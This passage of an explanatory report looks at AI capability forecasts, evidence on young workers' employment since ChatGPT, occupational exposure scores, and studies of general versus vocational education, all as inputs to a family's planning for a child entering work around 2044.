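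After the first proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation as deliberately slow. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but expected an arduous struggle for humans to understand the proof. The update announced no prize. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI does not intend to claim one.

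Superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also helped write the LEAP study, had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that the institute that awards the prize accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For the one earlier solution, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. A similar delay now would last until 2033, so LEAP's answer for 2030 could be "no" for a problem that AI solved in 2026. On a looser reading of the rule, a clear statement from the institute that AI had found a solution would be enough, even if it awarded no prize.

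So the experts may have given low numbers partly because they expected slow paperwork. Seventeen people who answered a similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also expected a longer wait. Their median forecast was December 2035, but their question was stricter because it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

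One surprise can noticeably raise the probability that a panel underestimates AI. Suppose either that LEAP's experts are well calibrated and a solution by 2030 really had a 20% chance, or that they systematically underestimate AI and the chance was really 60%. A solution is three times as likely in the second case, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be 75% sure that the panel underestimates AI. The 60% is invented for the example, but any plausible figure would also raise that probability.

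That is still far from conclusive. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and people discuss this question because the result was startling. The second proof adds less evidence than it seems to, because both proofs came from the same burst of progress within three months.

Some other evidence also suggests that the panel is too cautious about what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. LEAP had also used much the same three scenarios for 2030 as Karger's survey, and in 2025 its experts gave slow progress a 28% chance. In that scenario, human-run laboratories still make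 almost all scientific breakthroughs, which is already no longer true, at least in mathematics.

All of this concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it shows little about whether the panel is right about drugs, companionship or working hours, where people and institutions also have to change. Faster progress wouldn't change the economists' central forecast much either. Based on their own figures, if they became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to 55%. Someone who expects mass unemployment by 2044 because of AI's success in mathematics therefore disagrees with them about economics as well as AI.

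### Views in late 2026

The fastest well-known forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought AI that can replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. They reasoned that AI that improves AI research will produce better AI, which will improve the research further.

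The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such a feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects but still four years before a child born this month turns 18.

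LEAP's median forecast for AGI is later still, at 2050. The best case for a slow effect on work comes from the reasons economists gave Karger and colleagues. Their most common reason was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect. They also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit how widely people could use very capable AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the argument more precisely in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He counted the tasks that AI could affect and estimated how much money it would save on each. He calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, because most of the tasks were of low value or AI could not yet do them reliably.

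Acemoglu's method is sound for a fixed list of tasks that AI can do, but that list has grown a good deal since 2024. The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is more durable, unless AI can do whole jobs without much reorganisation.

### How far the dates move in a year

Forecasters also keep revising these dates. Until the AI Futures Project's November update, even its author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2029. According to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that AI would match the best experts in every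 field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. The wording of the question made a bigger difference. When the survey asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

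| Forecast | Before | After | Change within about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, fastest author | even odds by the end of 2028 | probably in 2027 | at least 1 year |
| Sentinel | 2031 | about 2028 | about 3 years |
| Patel | the mid-2030s or later | by 2030 | roughly 5 years |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years |

Forecasters who change their minds attract more attention than those who don't, so these cases are not typical. LEAP gives a better idea of how much experts' views change in general, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants' answers moved by less than a point,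 and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. But both ratings came before the autumn's results in mathematics, which may have changed more minds.

A revised forecast matters to a family if it moves the date across 2044, when the child turns eighteen. This is true whether the shift is three years, which is a sixth of the eighteen-year planning horizon, or thirteen, which is most of it. The AI Futures Project, Sentinel and Patel expected very capable AI long before 2044 both before and after their revisions, so a family that believed them had no reason to change a plan for the 2040s. For the slower forecasters, a small revision could matter a great deal. Erdil's date would cross 2044 if it moved five years later, and LEAP's would if it moved seven years earlier.

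The forecasts of the fastest change will be the first to be tested. By the end of 2027, when the child is one, it should be clear whether AI has replaced the best AI researchers. By 2030, Patel's forecast will have come true or failed. By then the family will have made few choices that are hard to reverse, so it loses little by waiting for these results.

### Three scenarios for 2044

Experts disagree too much for a single forecast, but three scenarios cover most of their views. The figures come from forecasts for 2050, so they may show slightly more change than will have happened by 2044.

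| | Gradual change | Large shifts between occupations | Most work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Helps in a quarter to two-fifths of working hours | Does much of today's office and factory work | Does nearly every paid task more cheaply than a person |
| People in the labour force | Just under 60% | About 55% | Well under 45% |
| Where the jobs are | Much as now, with more care work | Well over half in care and services, few in factories and trades | Where customers or the law insist on a person |
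| Main source of income | Wages | Wages, but with a larger share going to owners | Investments and government payments |
| Closest forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, under rapid progress | AI Futures Project, if employers adopt AI quickly |

In the first scenario, a young adult enters a labour market their parents would recognise, though the work within most occupations has changed. In the second, there is plenty of work, but someone who trained for a shrinking field may have to start again in another. In the third, a good education may not lead to a job, and a family's savings and the government's policies matter more than qualifications.

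Forecasts differ widely on how likely the third scenario is. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and, if it happens, gave roughly a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 2% chance of reaching the third scenario by that route. LEAP's answers imply something like a 30% chance that AGI will exist by 2044. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

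Averaging these numbers wouldn't help, because the economists' number is about whether people have work, while the other two are about what AI can do. Even the economists' number fits the third scenario poorly, since a country with 44% participation still has many people at work.

Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to believe either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a set of predictions called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up, such as chatbots turning into agents, while most of those about politics and culture did not. This record is a good reason to take the project's dates for AI abilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's view of employment in 2044, which depends on laws, prices and what customers will accept.

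Most economists and most of LEAP's experts expect something like the first or second scenario, and the events of 2026 make the slowest versions of the first less likely than they seemed a year ago. The third is a minority view among the people surveyed, but they have recently underestimated AI, and some serious forecasters think the technology for it could exist before the child starts school. A family can reasonably treat all three as real possibilities and distrust any plan that depends on whether the third has a 5% or a 40% chance.

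## Employment data on young workers since 2022

People starting work in the United States now are doing somewhat worse than those who started before the pandemic. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026).

Hiring figures are mixed. Entry-level postings on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7% (cited in Catrinescu, 2026, *The Capability Transfer*). But employers surveyed in the spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, up from a planned 2.4% cut the previous autumn. Economists disagree about how much of young people's difficulty comes from AI.

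### Payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is part of the cause comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Researchers ranked occupations by *AI exposure score*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for, and split them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

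The study's headline figure of 19% combines these two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there would have been 110 in 2026 if their numbers had kept pace with the rest. There were 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. The 19% is therefore the gap between the two groups, while the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11%. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

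Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. This is evidence against a general slump in those occupations, which should have hurt older workers too.

The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group in 2022, so their decline took about 6 points off young people's total employment. Growth elsewhere made up about 4 of those points, and the total fell by only 2%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. (The sample includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, and such firms tend to grow faster than the economy.)

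The gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them in exposed occupations. Young employees left their jobs at a lower rate than before, and base pay changed little. The people most affected are therefore those who never got a first job, and layoff counts don't include them.

Employment changes among young workers depended on how people used AI in an occupation, as well as on the occupation's exposure to it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but not consistently in those where people use it to learn, or to check or improve their own work. The economists separated the two groups using Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. One possible explanation is that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge from experience.

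### Doubts about the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they discuss several reasons for doubt.

Part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations reversed a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom and were over by November 2022, so the end of the boom does not explain the other 17.

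Education is a bigger problem, because graduates are concentrated in occupations exposed to AI. When the economists adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. The payroll data don't show which figure is closer to the truth. It is 18 if AI mainly replaces what colleges teach, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's real effect, but 9 if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared.

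ADP's clients also differ from American employers as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the same two fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. A gap of 2 points could be chance. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. The payroll study is therefore a better guide to jobs in banking than to jobs in teaching.

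### Remote work

The main rival explanation is remote work. New employees need someone to answer their questions and check their work, which is harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analyzed records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job postings. The data covered the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

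The researchers scored each occupation on AI exposure and on remote work. Used separately, the two scores predicted the fall in junior hiring about equally well. When both were used together, remote work remained a strong predictor and AI exposure became a weak one. In one version of the analysis, the junior share fell 1.7 points more in occupations one standard deviation higher on the remote-work scale, or 1.4 points more after controlling for AI exposure. The equivalent figure for AI exposure was 1.3 points, which dropped to 0.4 after controlling for remote work.

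The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall mostly on the same jobs. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' scores for AI exposure and remote work, where 1 would mean that both scores put occupations in exactly the same order. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom, so comparing them can't show which cause matters. The evidence has to come from occupations that rank high on only one list, such as therapists, who can work remotely but have fairly low AI exposure, or bank tellers and receptionists, who have high exposure but usually have to be present. These occupations are a minority, and other changes have affected them too. Tellers, for instance, were already losing work to mobile banking before ChatGPT.

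Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that can't be done from home, AI exposure predicted slower employment growth for young people. Adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still mattered. They think the two studies' results differ mainly because of the data. Lambert and Schindler judged who was junior from job titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

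In a test that the payroll study lacks, Lambert and Schindler identified firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. They found that the junior share of hiring at those firms later fell by about one percentage point more than at similar firms. They had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI.

There is also good evidence that remote work contributed to unemployment among young graduates. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) estimates that it explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The rise was small, from 3.1% before the pandemic to an average of 3.7% in 2022–25, and the 64% is a rough calculation. But the paper also uses records from a large company, which hired fewer inexperienced people when its offices closed. After the offices reopened, the company went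 back to hiring them, except for teams spread over several places.

Remote work fits the timing of the early part of the decline better than AI does. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. He argues that the two causes are connected, because remote work turned office jobs into separate written tasks that AI could then take over. Steele and Cruz (2026) cite some evidence for this in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*: firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in job advertisements.

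Remote work probably explains much of the decline up to 2024. It less naturally explains why the payroll gap has widened since 2025, because remote work had already spread by then. Harrington told Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) that the story could change over the next few years. Whether remote work or AI is the cause matters to families because firms can learn to train people remotely or bring them back to the office, but neither change would do much for a beginner whose tasks AI has taken over.

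### Firms that spend heavily on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that the firms that use AI most were hiring more beginners. If AI were replacing beginners, those firms should be hiring fewer. The researchers work for Ramp, which provides company payment cards, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, and they combined the two companies' records for 21,559 American firms.

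Firms that spent the most on AI, an average of $33.67 per employee per month, increased their total staff by about 10% and their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after they began spending, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Firms that spent little had no significant change in staffing.

That amount is too small to make the result convincing. A firm with 100 employees would be spending about $40,000 a year on AI, less than many employees earn, and hiring ten more people. It seems more likely that firms that were about to grow also bought more software. The study compared firms only with others that adopted AI later to allow for this, but a firm may choose to adopt AI when it expects to expand. Steele and Cruz also doubt that the spending caused the growth. The study is still useful evidence that a firm can buy AI and hire beginners at the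 same time.

### What exposure scores measure

Much of this research relies on exposure scores, so it matters how researchers produce them. Steele and Cruz compared six existing sets and added their own. The table omits one set by researchers at Anthropic, whose results are very similar to Steele and Cruz's because both use data on Claude.

| What the score uses | Year | Most exposed occupation | Better-paid jobs are |
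|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Claude and ChatGPT (Steele and Cruz) | 2026 | Data warehousing specialist | More exposed |
| An AI model's ratings of what AI can do | 2024 | Telephone operator | More exposed |
| People's ratings of which human abilities AI could help with | 2021 | Genetic counsellor | Much more exposed |
| Overlap between AI patents and job tasks | 2020 | Wastewater treatment operator | More exposed |
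| People's ratings of which work suits machine learning | 2018 | Mechanical drafter | Neither more nor less exposed |
| Skills that machines lacked (Frey and Osborne) | 2017 | Telemarketer | Less exposed |

Each of these scores ranks a different occupation first. Some, including the four newest, indicate that AI threatens mainly well-paid work, while others indicate that it threatens mainly badly paid work.

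Scores that use real data also depend on judgement. Steele and Cruz matched 1.9 million requests to Claude from one week in August 2025 to the tasks in each occupation. They assumed that AI could do 80% of the most frequently requested tasks and 5% of any task nobody had asked about. About 85% of tasks fell into the second group. They reduced the figure for some tasks, such as teaching, where people mostly used Claude as an assistant. They also used ChatGPT data, which covered only 41 broad kinds of activity.

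Steele and Cruz averaged five scores to depend less on any one method. They left out Frey and Osborne's, which was the oldest and most unusual, and Anthropic's, which would have counted much the same data twice. Averaging helps less here than with several forecasts of the same event, because counts of patents and chatbot requests measure different things. None of the five scores measures how many workers employers will want.

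Steele and Cruz then looked for occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Health-care practice, which includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had the most of these occupations. Skilled trades such as plumbing also did well. Health-care support jobs, such as nursing aides, had low exposure but also low pay. Most jobs in management, finance, computing, engineering and law paid well but had high exposure.

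This is a sensible starting point for someone choosing a career now, but it has limits. The pay figures are from 2022. The ranking counts occupations rather than workers, which favours fields that the government's database divides into many specialities. "Low exposure" means only that exposure is lower than in other jobs, so half of all occupations would be rated low even if AI could do most of the work in every one. Like Frey and Osborne's list, the ranking may go out of date before a newborn starts work.

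### When technology replaces people and when it needs them

A high exposure score can be good or bad for workers, depending on whether AI is a *substitute* for them, doing the work in their place, or a *complement*, making their work more productive. Steele and Cruz illustrate the difference with an office that produces reports using technology, A, and people's work, H:

output = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

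The number ρ, which is always below 1, describes how easily technology and people's work can replace each other. The closer ρ is to 1, the easier replacement is. With 10 units of technology and 10 of people's work, the office produces 10 reports whatever ρ is. Suppose better AI then doubles the technology to 20.

Output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5/20 + 0.5/10), or about 13.3 reports, if people remain essential (ρ = −1). It rises to about 14.8 if technology can easily replace them (ρ = 0.8), because the shortage of people then limits output less.

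The difference looks small but becomes much larger if customers still want only 10 reports. Solving the same formula for H gives how much human work the office would then need.

| After the technology doubles | People essential | People easily replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from 10 units of people's work | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| People's work needed for 10 reports | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| People's work needed for 10 reports if technology keeps improving | Never less than 5 | None, once technology reaches about 24 |

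The office could cut people's work by a third in the first case and by more than four-fifths in the second. It would cut none if lower prices led customers to buy about 33% more reports in the first case and 48% more in the second. So employment depends on demand as well as on the technology, and exposure scores measure neither demand nor ρ.

The balance can also change during a career. Steele and Cruz describe how American bank teller jobs grew between 1975 and 2010, despite the spread of cash machines. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved from handling cash to selling financial products. Then mobile banking reduced the need for branches, and teller jobs fell by two-thirds. Someone who became a teller at 20 in 1975 could have worked until 55 before the decline, while someone who started in 2010 entered just before it.

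### Using these figures at 17 and at birth

A 17-year-old who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will look for work in 2031, so these figures are already somewhat out of date for choosing a degree. They still show that first jobs in exposed office work have become harder to get, while experienced people in the same occupations are doing well. This is a reason to ask what share of a course's recent graduates found work in the field and whether the course includes work placements, but a weaker reason to give up a subject the student is good at, especially since other students may be avoiding it for the same reason.

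A first job among experienced colleagues helps the student whether AI or remote work is to blame. It offers supervision, which is harder to provide remotely, and practical knowledge, which AI seems less able to replace. A good start also matters beyond the first year. Emanuel cites research showing that people who begin looking for work in a weak job market tend to earn less and advance more slowly afterwards.

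The same figures give the parent of a newborn almost no help in choosing an occupation for the child. The payroll data since ChatGPT's release cover only 3.6 years. By the random-walk formula used earlier, with yearly shocks of 3%, a forecast from that much data is typically off by about 10% after five years and 31% after eighteen. Even these error estimates assume that the underlying trend stays the same. If the 19% gap kept growing at its average pace since 2022, it would exceed 70% by the end of 2044, but it could just as easily close if firms found new uses for beginners.

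The newborn's parent can also wait for more evidence. By 2040, when the child chooses subjects, researchers will have more than seventeen years of data since ChatGPT's release. Today's 22-year-olds will be 36, and their employment records will show whether those who struggled to find a first job caught up.

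## General and vocational education over a working life

If nobody can say which occupations will be hiring in 2044, an obvious response is to give the child a broad education. The reasoning is that occupation-specific skills lose market value when an occupation changes (economists call this *skill depreciation*), while general skills remain useful elsewhere. If occupation-specific skills depreciate faster than general ones, vocational training should help people find work when they are young but leave them worse off when they are older.

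The evidence on whether this happens can only come from older people, who left school long before AI could write coherent text.

### An advantage that fades with age

The best-known test is in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017). The study uses an international survey of adult literacy from 1994 to 1998, and its main results cover 10,615 men aged 16 to 65 in eleven European countries with large vocational systems. It offers no direct guidance about daughters because it leaves out women, whose participation in paid work had changed too much between generations for a comparison of older and younger women to be reliable.

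A man counted as generally educated if his last qualification came from an academic secondary programme or a university. He counted as vocationally educated if it came from a trade or business programme, or from a shorter course after secondary school. By this definition a doctor has a general education, although a medical degree prepares people for one occupation.

At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than vocationally educated men with the same years of schooling. The gap closed by 2.1 points every ten years:

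gap at age a = −6.9 + 2.1 × (a − 16)/10

It reaches zero at about age 49. By 65, the generally educated men were about 3 points more likely to be working.

The direction of this change is more certain than the age at which it happens. Hanushek and colleagues' estimate of that age rose from 49 to 54 when they took account of each man's literacy score. Their preferred version, which makes several further adjustments, implies about 59. Comparing young men with old ones directly makes the pattern easier to see.

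| Employment of generally educated men, compared with vocationally educated men | Aged 21–30 | Aged 56–65 |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven countries | 4.7 points lower | 6.1 points higher |
| Denmark, Germany and Switzerland | 6.7 points lower | 19.8 points higher |

Denmark, Germany and Switzerland have large apprenticeship systems, in which students split their time between a school and an employer. Their training is the most closely tied to particular jobs, and the pattern is strongest in these countries, as the theory predicts.

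Taken individually, only five of the eleven countries showed a statistically clear change with age, and the estimates for Belgium, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands went slightly in the opposite direction. The United States, Chile, Italy and New Zealand, which have small vocational systems, showed no such pattern. That may be partly because the survey measured education badly there. About 60% of the American men reported a "secondary-school equivalency", which could mean either kind of education.

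Vocational education's early advantage in pay ended much sooner than its advantage in employment. In a large German survey from 2006, generally educated men began to earn more than vocationally educated men at around 30. Hanushek and colleagues also estimated lifetime earnings, discounting later income at 3% a year. General education was ahead by 24% in Germany and 6% in Denmark, but vocational education was ahead by 8% in Switzerland.

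Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education pays off more in economies that change quickly, since output per person grew half as fast in Switzerland as in the other two countries between 1970 and 2000. That would matter a great deal to a family expecting rapid change, but evidence from three countries can't establish it. The lifetime figures also depend on the gap at the start of a career, and the researchers are less confident that education alone explains that gap.

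### The assumption behind the comparison

The survey interviewed 25-year-olds and 60-year-olds at about the same time, rather than following the same men for forty years. The study uses the older men to predict what will happen to the younger ones, which works only if the kind of person who chose each track stayed the same over time.

If a tenth of boys received a general education in 1950, all of them top students, and a third did by 1990, the older men with a general education would be an abler group than the younger ones. They might keep their jobs longer whatever they had studied, so general education would appear to become more useful with age even if no skill had lost any value.

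Something like this did happen, as the difference in literacy scores between the two tracks was larger among older men. But adjusting for the scores slowed the closing of the gap only slightly, from 2.1 points a decade to 1.9. By one calculation, unmeasured differences between the men could explain the advantage of the older generally educated men only if they mattered more than twice as much as literacy and mothers' education combined. This is fairly reassuring, although health and ambition may well matter more than a mother's schooling.

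Heavy work could also explain the pattern, since a bricklayer may stop at 58 because of a bad back even if his skills are still useful. Hanushek and colleagues tested this with the German survey, which covered 118,604 men and recorded the last occupation of those who had stopped working. They compared men within each of the same 88 groups of occupations, then dropped every occupation in which most workers often lift more than 20 kilograms or often stand. Generally educated men were still 13.6 percentage points less likely than vocationally educated men to work at 16, equally likely at 43, and 11.5 points more likely at 65.

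Vocationally trained men might also prefer to retire early. Plant closures help test this, since workers don't choose when their employer shuts down. Using Austrian records, the researchers compared 3,417 men who lost their jobs in closures in the 1980s with 21,504 similar men who did not, and followed them for up to ten years. The records didn't include education, so the researchers used blue-collar work as a stand-in for vocational training.

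| Age when the plant closed | Fall in employment, white-collar | Fall in employment, blue-collar |
|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | 21% | 8% |
| 40–44 | 19% | 9% |
| 45–49 | 21% | 5% |
| 50–55 | 26% | 33% |

Blue-collar men recovered better than white-collar men until about age 50 and worse after that. But collar color is a crude stand-in for type of education. By a strict definition, only about 13% of Austrian white-collar workers had a general education, so the table mostly compares two groups of vocationally trained men. The reversal after 50 also depends on measuring losses as a share of those still working. Many blue-collar men over 50 were leaving work anyway, so the same loss in percentage points was a larger share of those who remained. Measured in percentage points, the two groups lost about the same after 50, so the blue-collar advantage disappears with age but doesn't become a disadvantage.

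### Students on either side of a cut-off

The ideal test would assign teenagers to general or vocational tracks at random. Admission rules and school reforms sometimes approximate random assignment, and the results from studies that use them are much less favourable to general education.

In Finland, students finishing compulsory school at about 16 rank up to five programmes, and popular programmes admit applicants mainly by their grades. Students who just miss the cut-off for an academic school are much like those who just get in, but may attend a vocational school instead. In *Labor market returns to vocational secondary education*, Silliman and Virtanen (2021) compared these two groups among students who applied between 1996 and 2000.

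The simple averages look like Hanushek's results. Students from the general track overtook vocational students in income at about 27 or 28, and at 33 they earned €4,000 more a year. But for students near the cut-off, enrolling in the vocational track raised income at 33 by about €1,800, or roughly 6%, and this advantage showed no sign of shrinking. Enrolling made no difference to how many months a year they worked. The general track's lead in the averages must therefore come largely from the kind of student who enters it.

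The benefit was largest for students who had wanted a vocational place. Those who narrowly missed one and went to a general school worked almost 20% less at 33, although this estimate comes from a fairly small group. Parents who push a reluctant teenager into a general school to protect them from technological change may be doing harm.

The vocational students near the cut-off were also just as likely to earn a higher education degree, at about 30%. Finnish vocational programmes include mathematics and languages and allow graduates to go on to higher education, so the choice of track was less final than it sounds.

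From the late 1980s, some Swedish municipalities tried out vocational programmes that lasted three years instead of two and added general subjects: English, social studies and, for most students, mathematics. In *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?*, Hall (2013) examined what happened to these students in the recession of 2008 to 2010, when they were between 34 and 40. A deep recession is a good time to see whether general education protects people against economic shocks.

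Hall found that the longer programmes gave no protection against unemployment. Among men with below-average school grades, they raised the chance of at least 180 days of unemployment by 5.2 percentage points, from a typical level of 11.5%, probably because more of these students dropped out when the course became longer and more academic. This was a mild test, since general theoretical subjects rose only from about 13% to 22% of teaching time. But studies of graduates miss this drawback because they exclude students who drop out, who get limited benefit from a broad education they don't finish.

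Romania had a much larger shock. A 1973 reform required students to take two more years of general education before any vocational training, without changing their total years of schooling. It applied to people born from January 1959 onward, so men born a few months apart received quite different educations. Communism collapsed in 1989, and industry's share of employment fell from almost 45% that year to about 30% in 1995. Malamud and Pop-Eleches, in *General Education versus Vocational Training*, found that men affected by the reform were less likely to do manual or craft work but had similar employment and earnings between 1992 and 2002. Any advantage of general education should have been easy to see in Romania, because its economy had trained people for narrow jobs in state factories.

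(The reform was rushed, and many of the new academic classes used the same buildings and teachers as the old vocational schools. But Malamud and Pop-Eleches think crowded or poorly equipped schools are unlikely to explain the result.)

### Why the results differ

| Where | What the study compared | Oldest age covered | Effect of more general education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven countries | Older and younger men in each track | 65 | Less work when young, more when old |
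| Finland | Students near an admission cut-off | About 33 | Lower income, same employment |
| Sweden | Longer, broader vocational courses and the old ones | 40 | No less unemployment, and more for men with low grades |
| Romania | Men born just before and after a cut-off date | About 43 | Fewer manual jobs, similar employment and pay |

The studies disagree partly because they follow people to different ages. In the eleven countries combined, the employment advantage of vocational education reversed at 49 or later, and none of the other studies follows people that far. In the German survey it reversed at 43, about the age of the oldest men in the Romanian study when it ended. Silliman and Virtanen calculated that vocational education would fail to pay off over a lifetime only if its advantage immediately became a loss of about €2,000 a year until 65. They consider that very unlikely, but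 they have no data on these people after 50.

Age can't explain the disagreement over pay. If generally educated men overtook vocationally educated men at about 30 because of their education, some sign of it should have appeared in Finland by age 33. The German pay figures come from a survey with no test scores, so they can't separate the effect of academic schooling from the effect of being good at school.

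The studies also cover different people. Those based on admission cut-offs measure effects on students in the middle of the range, who could enter either track. Silliman and Virtanen think the vocational track might harm students with high grades who apply only to general schools. The vocational training differs too. Finland and Sweden teach it mostly in schools, while the advantage faded most where employers do much of the training.

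Overall, it is plausible that a general education helps people stay in work after 50, particularly compared with a narrow apprenticeship. The evidence that it pays better by mid-career for an average student is weak. Even the benefit after 50 may come from later training, because 37% of the generally educated men had taken a work-related course in the previous year, compared with 30% of the vocationally educated. A vocationally trained worker whose employer or government paid for courses might do just as well. (Whether schools can teach adaptability directly is a separate question.)

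### What a declining occupation costs

The argument for general education depends on workers losing a lot when the occupation they trained for shrinks. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) used Swedish records to measure this loss, comparing workers whose occupations later declined with similar workers whose occupations did not. The paper used occupational forecasts to identify declines that people had not expected, which are the ones a family can't plan for.

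Between 1986 and 2013, the decline of an occupation reduced its workers' total earnings by no more than 2% to 5% on average, or seven to seventeen months' pay. The loss came from lower pay while working, fewer years of employment, and more time spent unemployed or retraining.

This loss is surprisingly small, and it casts some doubt on the German lifetime figures. If workers whose occupations declined lost at most 5%, the loss of old skills can hardly explain a 24% difference between everyone in one track and everyone in the other. The Swedish result may not apply to Germany, but much of the German gap probably reflects who chose each track.

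Edin and colleagues found that workers who had been among the lowest earners in their occupation lost considerably more than average. A well-paid typesetter, for example, may have had skills or contacts that another employer wanted and a badly paid one lacked. Being good at an occupation may therefore give a child some protection later, even if the occupation shrinks, which is a reason to consider talent and interest as well as forecasts.

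Losses in the 2040s may also be larger than those in Sweden. Sweden has long spent heavily on retraining, and workers who left a declining occupation could usually move to a growing one. If AI reduced demand in many occupations at once, workers would have fewer occupations to move into.

### Technical degrees that date quickly

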